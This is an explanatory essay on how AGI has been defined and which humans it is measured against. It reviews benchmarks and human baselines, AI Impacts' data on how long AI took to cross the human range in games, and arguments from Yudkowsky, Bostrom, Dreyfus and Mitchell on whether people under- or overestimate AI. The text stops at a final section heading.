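# What people expect AGI to be able to do, and whether human cognition is the right yardstick

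## What AGI means and which humans it is compared with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent at many kinds of task. "General" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well, such as a chess engine. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a definition, but most of the ones they use count an AI as AGI if it does at least as well as humans over some range of tasks. The definitions differ over which humans and which tasks, and those choices determine whether a given system qualifies. The science journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

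### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the term AGI in 1997. His paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, examined how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the balance between armed states. He used the term for AI that would be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, could draw on general knowledge in its reasoning, and could do almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He compared machines with humans by whether they could take a person's place in such work, and wrote that they need not copy the brain or be conscious.

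He also doubted that machines would stop, or even pause, at the human level. He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already exceed human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence in various ways.

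The term arose a second time, independently, a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for ideas and that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" in "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives the date as 2001. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said he thought the phrase lacked pizazz and that he learned of Gubrud's article only later.

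He had reservations about the word "general" too, since every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. The definition in his book, as Burnell and colleagues reproduce it, describes systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. It does not mention people, and Goertzel still holds that the human level is "an arbitrary point", as he told Musser. General intelligence can therefore be defined without comparing it to humans, though most later definitions have kept the comparison.

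### OpenAI's definition

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the term AGI was used mainly by a small research community at the edge of the field. In *The AGI Mythology*, a critical account, the AI Now Institute dates the term's revival to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took it up. According to the institute, they first used it as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it a centerpiece of their marketing.

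OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The newspaper Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026), identifies two requirements in this definition. The system must be capable across different kinds of work, and autonomous enough to do that work without a person directing every action. An assistant that writes excellent code but needs a human to approve each step would not meet the autonomy requirement.

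The charter does not list economically valuable work, provide a test, or identify the humans whom the system must outperform. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the definition's emphasis on measurable performance a strength, but note that it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. A threshold of half of all tasks would give a different answer from a threshold of half of all wages.

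OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. A commercial agreement with Microsoft reportedly contained another test. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents that made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI. That threshold involves no comparison with human ability, and a company could meet it with a popular product with modest capabilities. The independent newsletter Tech Trenches, in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), reported that the two companies revised their deal in April 2026 so that revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on technological progress. The charter's definition still stands, although heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), reported that the company's newer statement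 of principles focuses less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power.

### Which humans, and which tasks

Other companies phrase the comparison differently. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft has described AGI as the point at which an AI "can match human performance at all tasks". The three companies disagree on whether AI must match or beat people, whether it must do so at most tasks or all, and whether physical work counts. None specifies which humans it means, and Fletcher and Khan point out that "human" could refer to the best person at each task, a random person, an average, or humanity as a whole.

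Researchers and forecasters are often more explicit about the comparator, meaning the person or group against whom they measure the AI.

| Comparator | A definition or threshold that uses it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A typical human | Carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, in Sarma and colleagues |
| A well-educated adult | Matches that adult's versatility and proficiency across core cognitive domains | Hendrycks and colleagues, in Sarma and colleagues |
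| The 99th percentile of a broad adult sample | Reaches that level in each of ten cognitive faculties | Burnell and colleagues, as a profile a system might show |
| The best professionals | Matches or exceeds them at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Greenblatt's "top-human-expert-dominating AI", in Sarma and colleagues |
| All workers together | Outperforms humans at every task | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in recent expert surveys, in Sarma and colleagues |

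Other definitions choose points in between, such as the professional at the 90th percentile. The standard in the last row is far higher than any individual could meet, because no single person can do every task. An AI that outperforms humans at every task has surpassed the workforce as a whole. Sarma and colleagues use the name HLMI for both this standard and the much lower one of the typical human, which can hide the difference between them.

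The proposal by Burnell and colleagues shows how a system with a single set of scores can meet some of these definitions and fail others. They would give the same cognitive tasks to an AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the share of people the AI outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. Suppose a system beats 95 percent of the sample on nine faculties but only 30 percent on the tenth, learning. It does not match a typical person in every faculty, because it falls below the median adult on learning. It might still outperform people at most economically valuable work, if most of that work requires little new learning on the job. It would fall short of the best professionals in several respects.

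People can also disagree because they weigh breadth and level of ability differently. Musser treats these as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (AI systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers of AGI research, rejects the label even for current systems. In his view, a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from less reading, and would not need the entire internet. New test results would do little to settle this disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas judges systems by the range of things they can do and Bach by how efficiently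 they learn.

### When, what and with what effect

People have expectations about when AGI will arrive, what it will be able to do, and what it will change. Someone who predicts a later date may well expect more of AI in 2030 than someone who predicts an earlier one, because they may be comparing AGI with different humans. Someone who compares it with the typical adult might expect AGI by 2030 and think that daily life will go on much as before, while someone who compares it with the best professionals might say 2045 and expect upheaval. People tend to mix up timing, ability and impact in conversation, so an earlier date sounds like a bolder claim.

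A forecast that others can check also needs an observable outcome, and for AI there are three broad choices. One is test scores, such as the best system's result on a mathematics exam by the end of next year. Another is useful work, such as whether a system can keep a company's customer records up to date without supervision. The third is social effects, measured by figures for productivity, wages and employment.

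A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the next. Burnell and colleagues want better cognitive tests, but they say such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it. Even if two programs find the same fix for a software bug, one that takes a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Social effects may come long after AI begins to do useful work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists somewhere, firms build it into widely used products and workflows, and society begins to change measurably. When American manufacturing electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because firms can distribute software almost instantly; ChatGPT reached 100 million users within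 two months. However, that figure measures uptake, not how much more those users produced.

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A single forecaster can also underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its social effects. The complaint that "people underestimate AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcome they were forecasting.

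### Benchmarks, baselines, saturation and jaggedness

Most evidence about AI abilities comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and scores it on how well it works out the rules and the goal and then reaches that goal.

A benchmark score can be compared with human performance only when there is a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Business Standard reports that human testers solve essentially all of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions, well behind the testers, but drew level with them at 99.9 percent with a setup that let it keep its own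 reasoning from one move to the next.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (Hindustan Times, 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A later model can improve on that by at most two points, even if it is vastly better at mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Old tests therefore tend to lose their value just as comparing systems with humans becomes interesting.

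Jaggedness is an uneven profile of abilities, in which a system succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy. Sarma and colleagues cite work that scored GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57 percent of the way to a well-educated adult and found critical deficits in long-term memory, an ability most adults take for granted. Unequal scores on two benchmarks are weaker evidence of jaggedness. Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, but without human baselines nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the model and how much to the difficulty of the tests.

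Jaggedness is also why the choice of comparator has such large effects. An AI with uneven abilities can pass the typical adult on most tasks many years before it does so on all tasks. If it were equally good at everything, it would reach both thresholds at about the same time.

This raises the questions of whether people expect too little or too much of AGI, and whether comparison with humans is a sound way to judge an AI. The answer to the first may differ between test scores, useful work and social effects. The questions are connected because someone who sees human ability as a natural ceiling may expect too little, and someone who sees an AI show human-like skill at one task may wrongly assume it has the same skill at the next. But forecasters can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the human comparison, such as misjudging how much companies will invest.

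## The view that people underestimate AI because they measure it on a human scale

Some researchers think people expect too little of AI because they judge it on a scale made for comparing one person with another. The best-known versions of this view come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). They argue that differences between people look large to people but may be small on a scale that includes all possible minds, so an AI could quickly go from seeming stupid to surpassing everyone. A related complaint is that once a machine has a skill, people stop treating that skill as a sign of intelligence.

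### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. People deal only with other humans in everyday life, he wrote, so their scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put the last two side by side because they both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only in some minor genes. The chimpanzee's brain is much less like either man's, he argued, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

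Bostrom described AI's progress along the same scale in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In his account, AI starts at zero, takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, and needs many more years to reach a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, but passes the cleverest humans moments later.

Suppose the village idiot scores 70 points for intelligence, Einstein scores 72, and AI starts at zero and gains one point a year. People who notice only differences within the human range will see nothing remarkable for 70 years, and then watch AI go from village idiot to Einstein in two, even though its progress never sped up. If the village idiot scored 20 instead, AI would take 52 years to cross the human range at the same rate, and people would have plenty of time to adjust their expectations. The argument therefore depends on how wide the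 human range is compared with everything below it.

Bostrom also gives reasons why people might miss progress below the human level, which a LessWrong reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 6: intelligence explosion kinetics*. If a system's performance depends on the better of two components, the weaker one can improve unnoticed until it overtakes the other. People may also pay little attention to improvement in something that still seems stupid. One participant objected that these reasons explain why people might mistake an easy problem for a hard one, but don't show that the problem is easy. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's case for rapid progress, but it doesn't undermine his explanation of why people might underestimate AI.

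The last step in the argument is that nothing in physics prevents AI from passing the human level. In the same talk, Bostrom observed that signals travel slowly along nerve fibers but can travel at the speed of light in a computer, and that machines' ultimate limits on information processing are far higher than those of biological tissue. Yudkowsky made a similar argument from evolution, noting that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Both arguments are good reasons to think that AI can exceed human ability, but they don't show how long it will take engineers to build such a system.

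Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, rejected the drawing when Yudkowsky showed it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about brains the size of planets, but he admitted that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

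### Whether similar brains imply a narrow range

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but argues that we can't learn much about AI from this. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) asks the reader to imagine a yard of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. Some are slow because they have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix one in an afternoon because it already contains almost all the design work that went into a fast one. Someone building a first car from scratch has no such design to work from, so getting it past two miles per hour is little evidence of how soon it will be fast.

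People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will vary in ability regardless of how hard it is to design a better mind. Grace's extreme case is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead brain long ago, but it did not then quickly overtake living people.

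A reader replied that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed that the difference was important and said her point was that similar structure does not guarantee similar ability. The reader also asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. She answered that the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has managed to design, and that it would be strange to have a good design that existed only in broken copies. This reply looks weaker now than it did in 2015, because developers have since made language models much more capable, partly by training similar designs with more data and computing power.

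Yudkowsky's anatomical evidence has another problem. A commenter discussing his essay on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The commenter meant this to support him, but it suggests that brains can share all their main parts and still differ enormously in ability.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander said he usually liked explanations based on mutations but thought Grace's left too much unexplained. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

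### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts tested the claim more directly by looking at several tasks on which AI has already gone from the level of a weak human to that of the best humans.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A beginner's rating of 800 (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 |
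| English draughts | Beginner (between about 1956 and 1961) | About equal to the world champion (1994) | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | Untrained player (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
| ImageNet image classification | Median of five untrained people (2012) | Better of two trained annotators (2015) | 3 |

The chess figure uses Elo ratings, which measure players' strength by their results against each other. For the starting point, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The end point has better evidence. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall, so AI Impacts instead used Rybka 1.2, which was rated 2902 in 2006, compared with Kasparov's 2851. Using Deep Blue's victory as the end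 point would still give a crossing time of forty years.

Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, to ninth professional dan. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), programs had probably passed the beginner level by 1987, though the early evidence consists of informed guesses. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version that DeepMind revealed that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

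AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses results against people instead of ratings. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and by one account it easily beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer.

The two ends of the StarCraft range are less comparable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts the range with the computer opponent that came with this strategy game in 1998, which had information that human players did not. The range ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional but not the best in the world. AI Impacts cautions that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can.

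Image classification is the only fast crossing in the table, and it has the weakest human baseline. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, including the researchers, who sorted photographs into categories with five guesses per image and no time limit. They got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. A trained annotator's error rate of 5.1 percent set the top of the human range, and a system beat it in 2015 with 4.5 percent. Few people practice this task, so nobody knows how well a talented specialist would do, and a higher top score would have made the crossing longer.

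In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's view, AI should spend a long time below the range of human ability and then cross it quickly. Image classification fits this pattern, with more than 14 years below the range and 3 within it. Chess reversed it, with almost no time below the range and then half a century inside it. The first complete chess program dates from 1957, and Moravec's graph already puts a machine at beginner level in that year. Draughts and StarCraft look much like chess.

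Board games may exaggerate this contrast, because a programmer supplies the rules, so the program starts close to the level of a human beginner. Slate Star Codex makes the related point that mice cannot play chess, so chess has no equivalent of the long progression from mouse to human intelligence. But programs still spent decades within the human range, which is evidence against the idea that AI must cross it in a moment.

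AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the range is large compared with the space below it, at least on tasks people care about. Its evidence includes a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, argues that on many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. These comparisons are only suggestive, because producing ten times as many papers does not mean someone's mind would be ten times as hard to build, and training and motivation also affect output.

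Someone who accepts the narrow-range argument can reply that these are mostly games, played by programs built for a single purpose. AI Impacts concedes that other tasks may behave differently, and that past crossing times are a poorer guide if future progress comes from a new source, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Bostrom gives another reason to expect a fast crossing, which is that an AI that reached human level could learn a great deal very quickly by reading the internet. One member of the LessWrong reading group asked why such a system would not have read most of it before reaching human level. That objection has proved right for language models, which developers train on vast amounts of internet text from the start.

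The same studies clearly support the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3558 by July 2020, more than 650 points above Rybka's in 2006, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit.

People can also underestimate AI on a task where the human range is wide and AI crosses it slowly. After AlphaStar's success at StarCraft, Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, who had not expected AI to be essentially superhuman at the game for perhaps "another couple of years".

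### The AI effect

The term "AI effect" refers to people's tendency to stop regarding a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, gave a well-known account of this. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, is supposed to have said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

Deni Ellis Béchard gives several examples of shifting standards in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). People had treated chess as a measure of thinking, but it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it barely made the news. A friend of Béchard's suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. If the friend is right, people underestimate current systems because their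 standards have risen with the technology.

Béchard also cites Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's special status. Hofstadter himself expected mastery of chess to require something like a general mind. Scene Wiki, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases his 1979 prediction that any AI able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry.

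Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any general intelligence. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He wanted AI research to explain how people play chess and how Kasparov understands a board, and he learned nothing about either from the victory.

By 2023 Hofstadter had become alarmed. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes him as saying that progress was "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard". The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that he pointed to the rapid advance of AI since Deep Blue, including victories at chess and Go that had once seemed unattainable. Language models also surprised him because their signals travel in only one direction, and he said in the 2023 interview that he would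 never have thought deep thinking could come from such a network.

Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. The writer Gwern, who publicized the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, while his public criticism of earlier language models circulated widely.

Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. By that criterion, Deep Blue had general intelligence in 1997, though it could not even play draughts. Hofstadter had underestimated what a specialized program could do and overestimated what success at chess would prove. People had used chess as a test of general intelligence because humans who are good at it tend to be good at other things. Deep Blue showed that this need not hold for machines,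 so it was reasonable to drop the test.

Revisions to tests of AI always seem to go against the machine, but this would happen even if no one were prejudiced. People discover that a test is too easy when something passes it without the ability they had in mind, so they have little reason to revise a test that no machine has passed. A better sign of prejudice would be a critic who drops a test after a machine passes it but cannot say which ability it failed to measure, or who adopts a new standard that most people could not meet either.

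### Applying a single scale to uneven abilities

The line from mouse to Einstein also depends on the assumption that a single quantity can measure intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attribute this assumption to Bostrom, who describes AI as rising from below the human baseline to roughly human level and then to the combined ability of all humanity. They object that any overall score depends on which tasks a researcher includes and how much weight each one gets. Two equally plausible choices of tasks and weights might give the same system very different scores.

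This is a practical problem because AI's abilities are uneven. Computers passed the best humans at arithmetic long ago, but according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, AI still struggles with tasks requiring manual dexterity that ordinary people do effortlessly. There may be no single moment when AI goes from village idiot to Einstein. A defender of Yudkowsky could apply his argument to one task at a time, as AI Impacts did. But the time AI takes to cross the human range then varies from three years to about half a century, and his drawing doesn't help predict how long a new task will take.

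People could still underestimate AI without believing in a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may be caught off guard if they wait for AI to act just like a normal person before concluding that superintelligence is near. A system could be far beyond humans in other respects for years before it loses its last obvious weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that one absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Likewise, they argue that an AI's high score on an IQ test is no reason to assume it has the other abilities that people with such a score tend to have.

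## The view that people overestimate AI because it resembles a human mind

An AI may have one human ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, and some researchers conclude from this that people expect too much of AI. Someone who can explain tax law clearly can almost always also count the hands in a photograph and remember what a client said last week. When a machine explains tax law, people tend to assume it can do these other things too, and researchers have studied this tendency in experiments. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a version of this argument in the 1960s about programs that played chess and proved theorems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made it about neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from data, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes it about language models.

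### The first-step fallacy

AI seemed to be advancing quickly in the early 1960s. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that each branch of the field had a dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulties. In machine translation, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many thought a full translation system would soon follow. Government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years without getting one. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few remaining were very hard.

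A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter caused similar excitement. It found a short proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this prediction was wrong.

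Dreyfus blamed these mistakes on the assumption that all thinking lies on one continuum. Programs did well at rote association and at tasks with simple, complete rules, such as draughts. He thought researchers could learn almost nothing from this about everyday language, where the meanings of words and their context depend on each other.

He later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him defining it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their earliest programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

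The monkey is a good example because everyone knows that trees do not reach the moon. We don't know whether a new AI technique has a similar limit, so the fallacy is a reason to treat an early success as weak evidence, not a reason to think the technique will fail. One of Mitchell's examples of the fallacy is a description of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". Developers have since built far more capable and versatile models, largely by extending the approach behind GPT-3, so it was a real step toward those models, even if they turn out to be a long way from AGI.

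### The ELIZA effect

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a conversational program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the user's own words into a question or prompt. A remark about someone's mother might lead to a request to hear more about the family, although the program had no information about what mothers are. Weizenbaum was dismayed when people confided in it anyway. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

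The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to treat a program as if it had human-like abilities because it converses like a human. R&D World reports that Marcus applied the term to current systems in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, where he called language models "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". He argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. If he is right, fluent text is good evidence that a model can predict sequences but poor evidence that it has the mind's other abilities. His examples of failures included models that could not label the parts of an elephant, or that drew five hands when asked for three.

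Anyone who read ELIZA's rules could see that it understood nothing, but reading a language model's code does not settle whether the model understands. Language models also write working software, and people can test whether it runs regardless of how human the model seems. The ELIZA effect is therefore a good reason to distrust impressions formed in conversation, but it does not show that measured performance is an illusion. Marcus's examples also concern the models of 2025, and developers may have fixed some of those errors since.

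### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell's paper is the fullest statement of the view. She attributes AI's repeated cycles of confidence and disappointment partly to four mistaken assumptions. The first, which Dreyfus had already criticized, is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

Another mistaken assumption is that tasks that are easy for people must be easy for machines, and that hard ones must be hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much work is involved. Mitchell thinks the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng made this mistake in 2016, when he wrote that AI could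 probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or in the near future. A glance at a busy street takes less than a second, but it draws on a great deal of knowledge about how people and vehicles behave.

Mitchell's third fallacy concerns names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs labels such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell also found wishful mnemonics in public statements, such as an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. In a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, she said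 that this kind of analogy often leads to "over attributing" abilities to AI.

Benchmarks have the same problem. By 2021 the best systems had beaten the human scores on several tests with names like "reading comprehension", and news outlets reported that computers were becoming better readers than people. The human scores typically came from paid online workers, and the tests covered only a narrow form of reading. A system could also answer correctly by using statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill the test was named after. This is the most useful part of Mitchell's argument, because researchers can check it by testing the same skill in a different form and seeing whether the system still succeeds.

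The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that human thought depends on the body, and Mitchell cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. She adds that emotions, desires and common sense may be inseparable from human intelligence, so she doubts Nick Bostrom's idea of a superintelligent machine that lacks them. But evidence about how people think does not show that a machine must think the same way. Concluding that an AI needs a body because humans do is the kind of reasoning from humans to machines that she warns against in the rest of her paper.

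### Optimistic predictions that failed

Dreyfus and Mitchell both point to a long record of failed predictions. The table combines examples from their papers with two other well-known ones, Marvin Minsky's from 1970 and Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016.

| Source and year | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
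| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation ... the problems of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, quoted in Life magazine, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Did not happen |
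| The Guardian, 2015 | "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver" | 2020 | Did not happen |
| Business Insider, 2016 | "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" | 2020 | Did not happen |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Radiologists remained in demand |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | "over a million cars with full self-driving" in a year | 2020 | Did not happen |

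Writers often date Simon's second prediction to 1965, when he republished it, but Mitchell traces it to a 1960 book. Minsky disputed the 1970 quotation, so the statement he published himself in 1967 is better evidence of what he believed.

Simon's case fits the first-step fallacy closely. In 1958, he and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that existing programs needed "only moderate extrapolation" to achieve results such as an important new theorem. Their chess program played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

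Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". His forecast was about how well software would read scans, though people often retell it as a forecast that the job would disappear. Employment in radiology had grown by late 2025, and radiologists still read scans for a living in 2026. Someone who reads scans as well as a radiologist has usually been to medical school and can also talk to the patient's surgeon or carry out a biopsy, but software that reads scans may not be able to do either.

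Driverless cars now exist, but on a much smaller scale than forecasters predicted for 2020. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in areas it has selected, and its competitor Cruise has closed. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that deployments were still "pretty minimal" and that more people were supervising the cars remotely than passengers might expect. Waymo has published data showing that its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, but driving safely on selected roads is a narrower achievement than being able to drive anywhere. A teenager who has just passed a driving test can drive in a town she has never visited, and people may have assumed that a car that drove well in Phoenix could do so too.

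These failures are consistent with the idea that people project human abilities onto machines, but they do not prove it. A forecast can also fail because of regulation or cost, and a chief executive may announce a date to encourage his staff. The list is also a biased sample, because people remember forecasts that look foolish. Mitchell's examples of optimism include a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, that "human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Whether he was right, as of 2026, depends on the definition of human level. Estimating how often forecasters are too optimistic requires a complete set of forecasts, including the accurate but unremarkable ones.

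### What promises do to a technology

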